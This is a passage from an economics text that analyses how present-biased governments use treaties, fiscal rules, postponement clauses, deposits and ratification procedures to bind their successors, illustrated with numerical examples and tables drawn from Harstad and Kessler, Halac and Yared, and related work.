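Harstad and Kessler also claim that some "shallow but broad" agreement always leaves every country better off than a deep but narrow one. The September 2024 version states this in its introduction without a proof. The running example shows where the claim holds for conventions. With β = 0.8, the largest stable deep treaty has four members at a spillover ratio of 0.1 and three at a ratio of 1. The table compares this treaty with a convention at 15 units that every country signs, and gives each country's gain per period over having no treaty.

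| | Member of the deep treaty | Outsider to the deep treaty | Any country under the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 countries, ratio 0.1 | 15.6 | 25 | 95 |
| 5 countries, ratio 0.1 | 15.6 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 countries, ratio 1 | 302.5 | 825 | 450 |

With 20 countries and small spillovers, every country prefers the convention by a wide margin. With only five, the single outsider does better under the deep treaty, because it benefits from the other four's restraint without contributing. With ten countries and fully global harm, switching from the deep treaty to the convention hurts the seven outsiders and lowers total restraint. The deep treaty's three members, at 37.5 units each, raise total restraint 82.5 units above business as usual, whereas the convention's ten signatories, at 15 units each, raise it by only 50.

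A shallow treaty can also have duties that rise with membership. If members give one another's interests a weight of 0.22, compared with 1 in a deep treaty, all ten countries join even when the harm is fully global. Each restrains itself by about 37 units, nearly as much as each of the three members of the deep treaty. Every country gains about 2,200 per period, far more than under the deep treaty or a convention with fixed duties. Unlike in a fixed-duty convention, each state's signature slightly raises the duties of all the others, so reciprocity adds to the value of commitment.

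The claim therefore seems to hold for large groups of states, but not in every case. Fixed duties suit problems like wetlands, where a government joins mainly to commit itself. For a global problem, modest duties that grow with membership work better, provided that members would do less if one of them left.

### States that differ in their bias

A state signs a given convention if its β is at most 2/(2 + α). Harstad and Kessler conclude that if states differ only in β, the signatories will be those with the strongest bias. Their model does not predict that these states will sign earlier than others, since each state that gains from signing signs immediately. The most biased states would sign first only if the organisers began with a strict duty and later relaxed it.

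When β differs across states, treaty designers must again choose between breadth and strictness. Suppose ten states each have business as usual at 10 units, and their β runs from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A duty that all ten accept is at most 10.5% above business as usual and adds 10.5 units in total. Seven states accept a duty 50% above business as usual, which adds 35 units. The largest total, about 43 units, comes from a duty 108% above business as usual, which only the four most biased states accept. If each state could take on the strictest duty it would sign, the total would be about 88 units. Such a treaty would give the heaviest obligations to the governments least able to keep their own plans, so other members might find it hard to trust.

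Harstad and Kessler connect this result to the finding that democracies, which have greater turnover in office, join environmental treaties more often than autocracies. Democracies also differ from autocracies in wealth and in what voters want, so the pattern supports the theory only weakly.

### When a large member leaves

In the 2025 version of their paper, Harstad and Kessler say that their model explains why the coalition will not unravel if, for example, the United States leaves the Paris Agreement. Under the convention, a member with β = 0.8 and a duty of 12.5 units gains 2.5 per period from binding its successors, whether 19 other states are members or 18. When a state leaves, the member loses the benefit of that state's restraint, but it would lose this whether it stayed or left too.

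A deep treaty also need not collapse when a member leaves. If one of four members leaves in the example with a ratio of 0.1, the other three each gain 2.5 from staying, up from 0.6. But they reduce their duties from 16.25 units to 15, whereas the remaining members of a convention continue to do as much as before.

So far, events fit the prediction that states stay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025), President Trump ordered the country's second withdrawal in January 2025. C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, pointed out that the United States would be the only UN member state outside the underlying UN climate convention if it left that too. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has said he is considering leaving the Paris Agreement.

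This is weak evidence for present bias, because membership requires little of a country that sets its own pledge. A time-consistent state whose pledge is close to business as usual would have little reason to leave either. According to Stanford's business school, where Harstad teaches, his modelling also shows that countries pledge a little more than they otherwise would because they prefer the extra cost to the agreement's collapse. If that is their motive, a large member's exit could change what the others pledge even if none of them leaves. The remaining parties' pledges are therefore a better test than the number of parties.

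### Budget rules linked by an interest rate

In Harstad and Kessler's model, governments know their future costs, so no unexpected shock makes them regret a duty. Harstad notes in his survey that committing to a particular quantity is not optimal when future costs are uncertain. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion in a World Economy*, Halac and Yared (2015) study this trade-off between commitment and flexibility in a model of budget deficits. They find that present-biased states may want looser rules when they act together.

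The model has many identical governments and two periods. Each government adopts a deficit limit before it learns how much it will need to spend in the first period. It then learns its need, which no outside body can verify, and decides how much to borrow. It gives the second period full weight when it adopts the limit, but multiplies that period's value by β < 1 when it spends. A tight limit stops a government with little need from overspending, but it also stops one that faces an emergency from borrowing what it needs. Governments can borrow only from one another, so the interest rate adjusts until total borrowing equals total lending.

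A government that writes its own limit takes the interest rate as given. The best limit binds every government whose need is above a cutoff θ* (theta), which satisfies

(average need among governments above θ*)/θ* = 1/β

Suppose needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 1, the government wants no limit. With β = 0.8, the cutoff is 1, so the limit binds half the time. With β = 0.5, it always binds, and since governments cannot all borrow at once, each ends up with a balanced budget. Bergmann and Moretti find a similar pattern for a single government that also chooses public investment. A balanced budget is worse than no rule under moderate bias, but under strong bias it is better than both no rule and a limit set at the deficit a social planner would choose.

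When governments choose one limit together, they take into account that a tighter limit reduces borrowing and so lowers the interest rate. Halac and Yared identify two opposing effects of a lower rate. It helps the governments with the greatest need, which borrow the most, and all governments value this in advance because any of them might end up in that position. But it also tempts every government that still has discretion into borrowing too much.

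If the bias is small, governments overborrow little, and the help that a lower interest rate gives needy borrowers matters more, so the joint limit is tighter than the limits governments would set separately. Even time-consistent governments, which would not limit themselves at all, gain from a joint limit. If the bias is large, the temptation to overborrow matters more. A government that limits itself tightly lowers the interest rate, which makes overborrowing more attractive elsewhere, but it ignores this effect when it acts alone. Together, governments choose a slacker limit, and the higher interest rate restrains all of them. Halac and Yared prove that the joint rule is tighter when β is above one threshold and slacker when β is below a second, lower threshold. Between the two, the answer depends on the details.

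In one of Halac and Yared's cases, with β = 0.5, needs between 0.5 and 1.5 and logarithmic payoffs, all governments are better off if they abandon their limits. Their equations imply that one plus the interest rate then rises from 1 to about 1.9. Total spending cannot exceed total revenue with or without limits. The higher rate restrains spending in place of the limits, while governments in need can still spend more than the rest. The welfare gain is small, since it comes only from smoothing out shocks, as Halac and Yared acknowledge.

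The model also implies that unusually strict members can harm the others. If the bias is large and a few countries add tougher rules of their own, the interest rate falls and the remaining countries borrow more. A central authority then does best to tighten the common rule, and the remaining countries end up with less flexibility and lower welfare. Halac and Yared relate this to the euro area, where Germany's deficit fell from 4.2% to 0.2% of GDP between 2003 and 2008 while Greece's rose from 7.8% to 10.2%. They also find cases in which governments should jointly cap their surpluses to keep the interest rate up, although no government would do so alone.

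Halac and Yared briefly suggest that the same reasoning applies to environmental quotas, because looser quotas raise the price of polluting materials and so discourage their use. This extension needs more care, because total spending is fixed in the budget model, so looser rules only change who spends. Looser quotas would leave total pollution unchanged only if the supply of the polluting material were also fixed. If producers can supply more at a higher price, looser quotas increase pollution, and the harm to other countries has to be weighed against any gain in discipline.

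### When cooperation removes a discipline

An older argument concerns governments that are tempted to break their promises to investors. A government may promise low taxes on capital so that people save and build factories. Once the factories exist, it can tax them heavily without deterring the investment already made. Investors foresee this and invest too little. But if capital can still move abroad, a government that raises its tax loses some capital to its neighbours, and this competition keeps taxes low. Harstad and Kessler credit Rogoff (1985), van der Ploeg (1988) and Kehoe (1989) with the conclusion that international cooperation can then be harmful. Governments that set their taxes jointly no longer compete for capital, so they can all tax it heavily once it is invested, and investors expect them to.

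Harstad reports two parallel results. Tabellini (1990) found that cooperation can make it easier for a government that may soon lose office to run a deficit, and Lohmann (1993) found that it can make it easier to let the currency fall. In both cases, cooperation weakened the reaction of other countries, which had been restraining the government.

These results are compatible with the idea of a self-committing treaty, because the governments set taxes together only after the factories exist, when they are already tempted to raise taxes. If the same governments had signed a binding cap on taxes before anyone invested, cooperation would have solved the commitment problem.

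### Which link, and whose rule

Whether a joint rule should be stricter than separate ones therefore depends partly on how one state's restraint affects the others. In Harstad and Kessler's model, one state's restraint benefits the others and leaves their temptations unchanged, so a joint rule should be stricter than the one each government would write for its own successors. In the budget model, restraint makes borrowing cheaper for the others and increases their temptation. Many real problems combine both effects. If a group of countries uses less oil, all countries suffer less climate damage, but the world price of oil falls, which gives countries outside the group a reason to burn more. The larger the fall in price, the less a strict treaty among a few states achieves.

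How strict the rule is also depends on who writes it and when. In the running example with β = 0.8, an arbitrator who proposes one duty for everybody can get 15 units, whereas a government that writes a pledge for its successors alone would pledge only 12.5. When costs are uncertain, governments may prefer to delegate the decision. Harstad describes a model by Hefeker and Neugart in which, if the next election is nearly even, a country's political parties agree that a common international agency should set policy instead of the governments in office. Such an agency could adjust to shocks without sharing the present bias of the governments that appointed it.

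## Obligations that start later, and the wish to postpone them again

Harstad and Kessler's treaty places no burden on the government that signs it, because its duties begin only in the next period. If they began at once, fewer governments would accept the treaty. For the same reason, the governments in office when the duties fall due would like to put them off.

### Two states and a joint halt

Suppose there are two identical states, each like the government in the first example, with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. Each can halt some activity for one period. A state that halts loses 10, and each of the two states gains 8 a period later, so if both halt, each loses 10 and gains 16. The table shows what a halt is worth to either state today.

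| | Both halt now | Both halt next period | One halts alone now | One halts alone next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns of 8 and 8, β = 0.6 | −0.4 | +3.6 | −5.2 | −1.2 |
| Returns of 12 at home and 4 abroad, β = 0.6 | −0.4 | +3.6 | −2.8 | +1.2 |
| Returns of 8 and 8, β = 1 | +6 | +6 | −2 | −2 |

Both biased states reject a joint halt that starts now, because they value the return of 16 at only 9.6, but they accept one that starts next period. Two time-consistent states would accept either.

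When one state's halt returns 8 to each state, neither would bind itself alone on any date, so each needs the other's promise. When the halt returns 12 to the state that halts and 4 to the other, the joint values stay the same, but each state would gain 1.2 by committing its successors to a halt even if the other never halted.

When the date arrives, the new governments face the same figures as their predecessors. Halting is worth −0.4 to each, cancelling is worth 0, and halting one period later is worth 3.6 if they believe the new date will hold. Postponing by one period therefore gains each state 4, because the cost of 10 counts as only 6 in the future, while the return has the same weight either way. This gain does not depend on the size of the return. If each halt returned 9 to each state, halting now would be worth +0.8, but both governments would still prefer to wait.

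When both states want to postpone their obligations again, they can generally change the treaty by agreement. This differs from a breach, in which one state gains at the other's expense.

How long states keep postponing depends on how well they foresee their own future behavior. *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* (2023) gives the example of a player with β of about 0.9 who must pay 100 to take up an opportunity that loses 10 in value each day. Paying 100 today feels like paying 111 tomorrow, so waiting a day seems to save 11 and loses only 10. A naive player expects to pay tomorrow but makes the same choice every day, so even mild bias can produce endless delay.

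A sophisticated player does better if there is a final deadline. Suppose that a task must be finished by the fourth period, and that putting it off brings relief worth 15 but a loss of 10 for each period until it is done. In the third period, the player would wait until the fourth. In the second, the player foresees this and acts, because waiting would mean losing 20 for relief worth 15. In the first, the player can therefore wait, knowing that the task will be done in the second. The player reasons backwards from a deadline that nobody can move, and a treaty has no such deadline if its members can amend it.

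### The same wish in the treaty model

Harstad and Kessler argue that fewer states would join a treaty that took effect immediately, though they don't calculate how many. In the running example, where business as usual is 10 units, the spillover ratio is 0.1 and β is 0.8, their payoffs imply a drop from four members to three. If the four-member treaty's duty of 16.25 units began at once instead of next period, the fourth member would lose 15.8 in the signing period and gain 0.6 in each later one. With δ = 0.9, the later gains add up to only 5.6, so it would stay out. A third member would lose 10 at first and gain 22.5 afterwards, so it would still join. In later slides, Harstad likewise says that treaties can make use of domestic commitment problems especially when they cover future decisions rather than present ones.

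Harstad and Kessler do not ask what the members would do together when the start date arrives. The derivation that follows is therefore not theirs, though it uses their payoffs. Suppose that the m members of a deep agreement can jointly reset their duty. If each restrains itself by a units in the current period, each gets

δ(γ + (m − 1)ε)C·a − (b/2)a²

For any later period, leaving aside the ordinary discounting by δ, the payoff is

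δ(γ + (m − 1)ε)C·a − (βb/2)a²

The first expression is largest at β·a(m) and the second at a(m), the duty in the treaty. The members would therefore choose only the fraction β of the agreed restraint for the current period and the full amount for later periods. This fraction does not depend on the number of members or on the spillovers. In the example, the four members would reduce their duty from 16.25 units to 13 for now and leave it at 16.25 for their successors, who would do the same.

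Each member gains 5.3 from this reduction in the period when it happens. If every later group of members makes the same reduction, today's members lose 4.2 in each later period, a discounted total of 38 with δ = 0.9. They would therefore keep the full duty if they believed that one reduction would lead to all the others. In general, this belief is enough to make them keep the duty when δ(1 + β) is at least 1.

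Yet regular resetting does not remove all the value of the treaty as a commitment, because the successors must still take the harm to other members into account. It also lowers the duty, which makes joining more attractive. If states foresee that the members will reset the duty every period, and if nobody can withdraw, the payoffs imply that a coalition is stable up to

m ≤ 1 + (2/β)(1 + (1 − β)γ/ε)

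This gives three members when β = 1, as before, but eight in the running example.

| | Members | Restraint by each | Total added to business as usual | Gain per member, per future period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 4 | 16.25 | 25 | 15.6 |
| Duty reset every period, same members | 4 | 13 | 12 | 11.4 |
| Duty reset every period, membership open | 8 | 17 | 56 | 43.4 |

For a given set of members, resetting is harmful. When more states can join in response, it can be better than a fixed schedule because, like a modest treaty, it attracts more members. This advantage depends heavily on the condition that nobody can withdraw, since a government in office would find the eight-member treaty burdensome in its own period. It also depends on members being able to reduce their restraint by degrees. In the two-state example, they can only halt or not halt, and a treaty that they can reset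 every period produces no halt.

### Why a treaty would start in twenty years

Present bias in its β–δ form explains why governments want an obligation to start later than today, but not why they would choose a date decades away. Every future payoff carries the same β, so β cancels out whenever a government compares two future dates. *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* likewise proves that biased and unbiased players make the same choices in bargaining when all payoffs lie in the future.

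With δ = 1, the joint halt is worth 3.6 whether it starts in one period or in twenty. With any ordinary discounting (δ < 1), a later start is worth less. For a permanent duty the loss is severe, because each period of delay also removes a period of benefits. At δ = 0.9, a treaty that starts after twenty periods is worth 13.5% as much to its signatories as one that starts after one.

The length of a period may explain part of the delay. If a government's decisions hold for a four-year term, the next period may be four years away. But this would explain a twenty-year delay only if governments could not undo one another's decisions for twenty years, and such governments would have little need for a treaty.

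A second explanation is that a party's chance of holding office falls gradually, whereas Harstad and Kessler's formula for β uses a constant p. A party in office this year will probably be in office next year but is much less certain to be in office in ten years. Suppose that the party in power keeps office each year with probability 0.9, and that a party out of power regains it with probability 0.1. Suppose also that a dollar loses 80% of its value to a party that is out of office, as in the earlier example with Δ = 0.8. Before ordinary discounting, a cost of 10 next year counts as 9.2 to the party, but the same cost in twenty years counts as only about 6. The return is worth 9.6 to the party whoever governs.

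Smoothly declining discount weights could also matter. Under true hyperbolic discounting, the weight on a payoff k periods away is 1/(1 + κk), where κ measures impatience, so the weight keeps falling steeply for some time after the first period. The table compares three ways of calculating the present value of a joint halt that costs 10. The calculations for β–δ discounting and for the falling chance of office both include an ordinary discount factor of 0.95. The hyperbolic calculation sets κ to 2/3, which gives the next period a weight of 0.6.

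| Years until the halt | β–δ discounting | Falling chance of office | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

A party with a falling chance of office prefers a start about eight years away. Hyperbolic discounting leads to a delay of only two years, but longer for measures that are barely worthwhile. If the joint return were 12 instead of 16, the preferred start would be about nine years away, and the agreement would be worth only 0.14. Neither explanation makes twenty years the best choice with these numbers, though a party more secure in office would prefer a delay longer than eight years.

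A naive government that discounts at all prefers a start date next year to one in twenty years, so naivety does not lead it to choose a remote date. It may see little harm in one, though, because it expects its successors to act early. Naivety can still produce a long delay through many short postponements.

Some treaty deadlines have slipped, but that alone does not show that the governments that set them were naive. In *Promises, Promises…* (Carrillo and Dewatripont 2001), a sophisticated person promises future effort and is penalized for falling short. If the penalty for a small shortfall is small and each further step adds more, the person promises more than they expect to deliver, because even a promise they will partly break makes them work harder. If the first step adds the most, they promise only what they will do. Governments that can slip by a year with little penalty might likewise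 set an early date while expecting to miss it.

An agreement's obligations may also start late for reasons unrelated to bias. Firms and ministries may need years to replace equipment or train inspectors, and a time-consistent government would allow for that. Such a government would not want to postpone again when the date arrived, unless it had learned something new.

### Whether other parties make a commitment firmer

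Harstad and Kessler argue that a treaty is harder to reopen than a domestic rule because the other parties have a say. Their argument draws on Asheim's *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* (1997), which treats a single planner's ability to keep to a plan and a group's ability to resist renegotiation as the same kind of problem. According to Harstad and Kessler, a treaty can survive renegotiation if its penalties hurt the defector more than the other parties, or if the defector has no bargaining power in the new talks.

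Both conditions assume that there is a defector. When every member wants to postpone, nobody insists on the penalty. In the running example, a single government that can revise its own plan reduces 12.5 units to 10, and four members that can revise their treaty reduce 16.25 to 13, which is 0.8 of the original amount in both cases. Having several parties therefore protects against a change that only one wants, but not against a change they all want.

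Harstad proposes trade agreements with penalties that would survive renegotiation. If a country's environmental policy gets worse, tariffs shift in favour of its trading partner. The penalty transfers gains to the partner without destroying them, so the partner has no reason to waive it. But if both countries fall behind together, their penalties largely cancel out.

The members might still refrain from postponing because they fear the precedent. In *Revision proofness*, Ales and Sleet (2014) examine a similar fear in games played by a dynasty, a sequence of decision-makers much like successive governments, and ask which plans survive if several players can deviate together. A plan fails this test if only the threat of a worse path sustains it and the players could together switch from that path to a better one. The threat of endless postponement seems to be of this kind, because after the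 first postponement every government would like its successors to return to the full duty. But Ales and Sleet find that, in an important class of games, carefully choosing what follows a deviation can make many plans survive, and sometimes all those that ordinary equilibrium allows. Renegotiation therefore weakens the fear of precedent but does not always remove it.

Time-consistent parties do not face this problem. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, models players who repeatedly form and dissolve binding agreements and who discount the future at a constant rate. He proves that an agreement among all the players, once reached, never dissolves, whatever the discount factor and whether ending it takes everyone's consent or only one party's. Part of the reason is that players who would want to dissolve it would not have signed it. That reasoning does not hold under present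 bias, because the governments that sign an agreement and the governments that must later meet its obligations value it differently. Heitzig's model also assumes unlimited side payments and agreements that take effect at once.

Time-consistent members can still jointly want to postpone if some are more patient than others. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2015) prove that any efficient way of combining different time preferences is time-inconsistent unless one person decides for everyone. Adding up the members' payoffs always produces present bias. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the participants who chose for a group showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

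This could happen in a treaty between two states, A and B, that have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and are not present-biased. Each state's halt costs it 10 and returns 7 to each state one period later. A joint halt now is worth +2.6 to A and −3 to B, so A's gain is too small to compensate B. A joint halt next period is worth +2.34 to A and −1.5 to B today, so A can pay B to sign an agreement to halt then. When the date arrives, B would pay up to 3 to cancel, and A would accept anything above 2.6.

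Basu and Conning (2016), in *Breakable commitments*, describe the same trade in banking. A saver may pay a bank to lock up savings but later be willing to pay it to unlock them. The bank's promise to refuse is credible only if reopening the contract would cost the bank more than it would earn. They argue that non-profit lenders can make this promise more easily because their owners cannot keep the gain. By this standard, a treaty partner with the same bias is poorly suited to holding a state to its commitment, since it wants the delay too.

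### Rules for amendment and termination

Unanimity gives each member a veto, but this helps only if at least one member will use it. Suppose that one of the two states in the first example is time-consistent and that both have a δ of 0.95. Postponing the joint halt by one period lowers the time-consistent state's payoff by 0.26 and raises the biased state's by 3.8, so a small payment is enough to get the time-consistent state's consent. If the time-consistent state foresees that one postponement will lead to others and that the halt will never happen, it refuses, because it stands to lose 5.2 while the biased state gains only 0.9 from cancelling. A veto therefore protects the treaty when the member holding it understands the others' bias. *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* makes a similar point about bargaining, where an unbiased player who fails to recognise the other's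 bias can lose more than the biased player does.

A delay before amendments take effect does not rely on any one member. If a change to the schedule takes effect only one period after the vote, members can ease only their successors' obligations, not their own, and they want their successors to stay bound. In the treaty model, they would vote to leave the duty at 16.25 units. A notice period for withdrawal has the same effect on a single government, which matters because most treaties let any party withdraw, as Heitzig observes. The delay has to last at least one period, until a different government has to meet the obligation, so one year may be too short. The members could still agree unanimously to set the rule aside, so it works best where a new agreement needs slow approval at home.

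How often the parties meet also matters. In Carrillo and Dewatripont's model, a producer promises effort to a monitor and pays the monitor if caught shirking. Both are present-biased. The monitor can check the work only when the two meet, but they can also renegotiate whenever they meet. If they never meet, the producer can shirk without being caught, and if they meet all the time, renegotiation undoes the promise, so the best frequency lies in between. Under many treaties, the parties hold regular conferences where they both review progress and revise obligations. The model suggests separating these tasks, with frequent inspections by a body that cannot change the schedule and rare meetings at which the parties can change it.

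Staggered starts give the members different interests on any given date. Suppose that A halts in the first period and B in the second, and that each halt returns 8 to each state. In the first period, the plan is worth −0.4 to A and +3.6 to B, so B will not agree to cancel it. But if A proposes moving both halts back by one period, B loses nothing when δ = 1 and very little otherwise, so again B has reason to refuse only if it foresees further delays. Staggering also gives B more reason to break its promise, because once A has halted, B has already secured the benefit of A's halt.

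An early first step can be much smaller than the full obligation. If the four-member treaty required 13 units in the signing period and 16.25 afterwards, the fourth member would lose only 1.5 at the start instead of 15.8, and at δ = 0.9 its later gains would exceed this loss. Members would accept some restraint immediately, but a small first step does not by itself stop them from postponing the larger one.

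A first step helps more if it reduces the cost of the later obligation. In the two-state example, suppose each government can spend 1 now on preparations that reduce the cost of its halt from 10 to 9. When the date arrives, the joint halt is worth +0.6 instead of −0.4, so the governments prefer it to cancelling. The preparations are worthwhile from the start, because −1 + 0.6 × (16 − 9) = 3.2. The governments in office would still prefer to wait one more period if they trusted the new date, but they would halt if they expected the delays never to end.

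Deposits work best if the money changes hands on the day the obligation falls due. A government with β = 0.8 needs a later reward of 125 to accept a cost of 100, but a same-day payment of 100 is enough. *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* concludes more generally that devices aimed at immediate payoffs are always better than those aimed at delayed ones.

In the two-state example, a deposit of 0.4 that each state gets back when it halts is enough to stop both from cancelling. Preventing a one-period postponement takes a deposit of 4, provided that a late state forfeits it. Paying 4 now and getting it back next period costs the signing government 1.6 in present value, which leaves it a gain of 2.0 from the treaty. If a late state only had to wait longer for its money, the deposit would have to be 10. That would cost the signing government 4 in present value, more than the 3.6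 that the treaty is worth to it.

The members could also vote to return the deposits when they postpone the halt. A deposit therefore needs an outside holder that the members cannot jointly instruct and that gains nothing by agreeing to a delay.

Where no such safeguard is available, the treaty can ask for less. Suppose that reopening the treaty costs each member an amount K, in political effort or embarrassment. In the treaty model, the members will then leave a duty of a units alone as long as

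(b/2)(a − β·a(m))² ≤ K

With four members and b = 1, a reopening cost of 2 protects a duty of up to 15 units, and protecting the full 16.25 units takes a cost of about 5.3. Basu and Conning (2021), in *Threats to Commitment*, find the same pattern in loans and savings. Contracts that must withstand renegotiation make partial concessions to the customer's later wishes, because making none would lead to a costlier renegotiation.

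The terms may also need to allow postponement in real emergencies. *Commitment Contracts* (Bond and Sigurdsson 2018) studies when a contract can provide both commitment and flexibility. Its key condition is that people who want to consume a lot today place a low value on extra consumption later. For a treaty, this suggests letting a state delay in return for a heavier duty afterwards. A state in a temporary crisis could accept this exchange, since it expects the later duty to be easy to bear. But a present-biased government without a crisis might accept it too, because its successors would bear the heavier duty. The exchange therefore also needs to place some burden on the government that asks for the delay.

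## Signing, ratification and entry into force

In Harstad and Kessler's model, a government joins a treaty in a single step and the duties begin one period later. Joining usually takes three steps in practice, and different people decide at each. The government in office signs the text. A legislature or another domestic body then ratifies it, sometimes years later and under a different government. The duties become binding only when the treaty enters into force, which can depend on whether other states have ratified it.

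The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has separate articles on signature, ratification and entry into force. Any state may sign. Signatories then ratify according to their own constitutional processes. The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified.

### When the ratifier disagrees with the negotiator

Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) described international bargaining as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and must each also win approval at home. He used "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out a deal. If labour unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed, even if parliament approved the programme.

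Putnam defined a country's win-set as the set of agreements that would win approval at home. The domestic vote is a yes or no, because any change to the agreement needs the other side's consent. A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

Harstad gives a simple version in which two countries divide a joint contribution of fixed size. Suppose the total is 40 units. Each unit is worth 10 to each country, and contributing x units costs (k + x)²/2, where k is higher for a person who finds contributions more costly. Without a deal, each country contributes 10. If both negotiators have k = 0, they agree on 20 each. The table shows what happens when one country's ratifier has a higher k and everyone else has k = 0.

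| k of the ratifier | Most the ratifier will accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 20 each |
| 5 | 20 | 20 each |
| 10 | 18.3 | 18.3, and 21.7 for the other country |
| 15 | 17.0 | No deal, since the other country would have to contribute 23 and will accept at most 22.4 |

A moderately reluctant ratifier gets its country better terms, but a very reluctant one prevents the deal. If both countries have ratifiers with k = 10, the ratifiers will accept only 36.6 units between them, so there is no deal even though both negotiators want one. Harstad notes that a country may deliberately choose a reluctant ratifier to improve its terms, and that the talks may fail when both countries do so under uncertainty.

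If negotiators can also change the size of the deal but do not know what their ratifiers will accept, they tend to agree on a smaller one. Harstad credits this result to Köke and Lange. He adds that a less ambitious deal can attract more members, as with the modest treaties discussed earlier.

Ratifiers may also object to a policy because it will be hard to undo. In another of Harstad's examples, two decision-makers must both agree before a policy can be introduced or repealed. Suppose one wants the policy whenever its benefit exceeds 0.3, the other only when it exceeds 0.6, and next period's benefit could be anything between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, the reluctant one will accept the policy today only if the benefit is above 0.64, because the other might later block its repeal. The permanence that attracts a present-biased government to a treaty can therefore deter a ratifier who expects to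 disagree with later governments.

Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise it could keep, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the agreement ratified. Present bias adds a case that fits neither well. A government that has the same preferences as its predecessor and faces no opposition may still decline to ratify its predecessor's treaty, because a burden that used to lie in the future is now immediate.

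### Fixed dates and fixed intervals

Whether a later government will want to ratify a treaty its predecessor signed depends on how the treaty sets the start of its duties. Harstad and Kessler do not study ratification, so the following is inferred from their model. In their convention, the gain from joining is the same in every period. The gain from ratifying should also stay constant if each state's duties begin a fixed interval after it ratifies. A later government would then find ratifying as favourable as the signing government did.

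If a treaty's duties begin on a fixed calendar date, a government that ratifies after that date must comply at once. In the earlier example where a halt returns 12 at home, a government gains 1.2 by committing the country to a halt next period. If the treaty's date has arrived, ratifying means halting now, which is worth −2.8 to the government, so it refuses.

For a permanent duty, the difference is smaller. In the running example, a government with β = 0.8 accepts a duty of up to 15 units with a period's notice. With δ = 0.9, it would still accept up to 14.4 without that notice, because the gains from binding its successors permanently outweigh one costly period. With δ = 0.5, the limit falls to 12.2. Fixed dates should therefore matter most for one-off obligations, for duties whose cost comes mainly at the start, and for governments that heavily discount the future.

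As with delayed amendments, the interval between ratifying and being bound has to outlast the government in office. A state that ratifies the test-ban treaty after it has entered into force would be bound on the 30th day after depositing its ratification, so the government that ratified would have to comply itself.

### Putting off ratification

Ratification itself burdens the government that seeks it, which may have to spend time in the legislature and make concessions to win votes. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of how leaders get arms-control treaties approved, mentions deals with other elites as one way to get around domestic constraints.

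Let K be this political cost, and let V be the value of the treaty to the government in office at the moment it ratifies, with duties that start a fixed interval later. Ratifying now is worth V − K. Ratifying next period is worth δV − βδK today. All of the treaty's payoffs already lay in the future, so a delay reduces them only by δ, whereas K moves from the present to the future and loses weight by both β and δ. A government that trusts its successor to ratify next period prefers to wait if

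K(1 − βδ) > V(1 − δ)

With β = 1, the condition for waiting reduces to K > V, so a time-consistent government ratifies any treaty that is worth more than it costs. With K = 2, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, the left side is 0.86, and waiting looks better for any treaty worth less than 17.2. A naive government would put off a treaty worth 10 every year, each time expecting to ratify it the next year.

A sophisticated government ratifies if it expects its successors to wait too long. With the same K, β and δ, the condition gives these results:

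| Value of the treaty (V) | Time-consistent government | Naive government | Longest delay under sophisticated governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ratifies at once | Never ratifies | 11 periods |
| 5 | Ratifies at once | Never ratifies | 4 periods |
| 10 | Ratifies at once | Never ratifies | 1 period |
| 20 | Ratifies at once | Ratifies at once | None |

The last column assumes that governments hold firm beliefs about when a successor would act. Even so, sophisticated governments delay for a limited time instead of forever, and the delay is short unless the treaty is barely worth joining.

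The result depends heavily on the length of a period. If a government can reconsider every month instead of every year, with the same yearly discounting, it loses much less from each delay, and the threshold rises from about 17 to about 190. A deadline for the legislature's vote removes many of these chances to wait.

An advantage of a fixed start date is that it can serve as such a deadline. Suppose the duties begin in ten years for every state that has ratified by then. Ratifying early makes nothing happen sooner, so even a time-consistent government would leave the cost to a later one. But the last government before the date must ratify or lose the treaty's benefits for at least a while, and it will ratify if V exceeds K. Under the interval rule, no government faces that choice. A treaty could combine the advantages of both rules by setting a closing date for ratification and starting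 each state's duties some years after it ratifies. Members would have to resist extending the closing date.

The cost K also depends on when elections fall. Harstad cites Cazals and Sauquet's finding that developed countries are less likely to ratify environmental treaties before an election, whereas leaders of developing countries often ratify before one to improve their chances of winning. Developing countries tend to get preferential treatment and outside support in return for joining, so ratification may bring their leaders an immediate benefit instead of a cost.

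### Minimum-participation clauses

Many treaties enter into force only once a set number of states, or certain named states, have ratified. In the basic game, such a clause can solve the free-rider problem. With time-consistent states, a fully global problem and ten members, a state gains 31.5 by leaving if the other nine continue. If the treaty lapses unless all ten take part, the same state loses 40.5 by leaving, which is the treaty's full value to it.

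The threat is hard to believe, however, because each of the nine remaining states would still gain 32 by continuing without the tenth. They would be tempted to drop the clause or write a new treaty.

A demanding entry-into-force clause also lets one reluctant state hold up the rest. Harstad shows that when every country has a veto and nobody can offer side payments, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the number of countries grows. If 44 states each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10%. At 99% each, it would still be only 64%. If states followed one another's example, these figures could be higher or lower.

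Again by inference from the models, present bias makes such a clause more harmful in two ways. First, a government that ratifies to bind its successors does not bind them until the last required state has ratified, so the commitment is worth little to it in the meantime. Second, while other required states have yet to ratify, ratifying this year instead of next does not bring the treaty into force sooner. The loss from waiting, V(1 − δ), disappears, so any political cost is a reason to wait, even for a time-consistent government.

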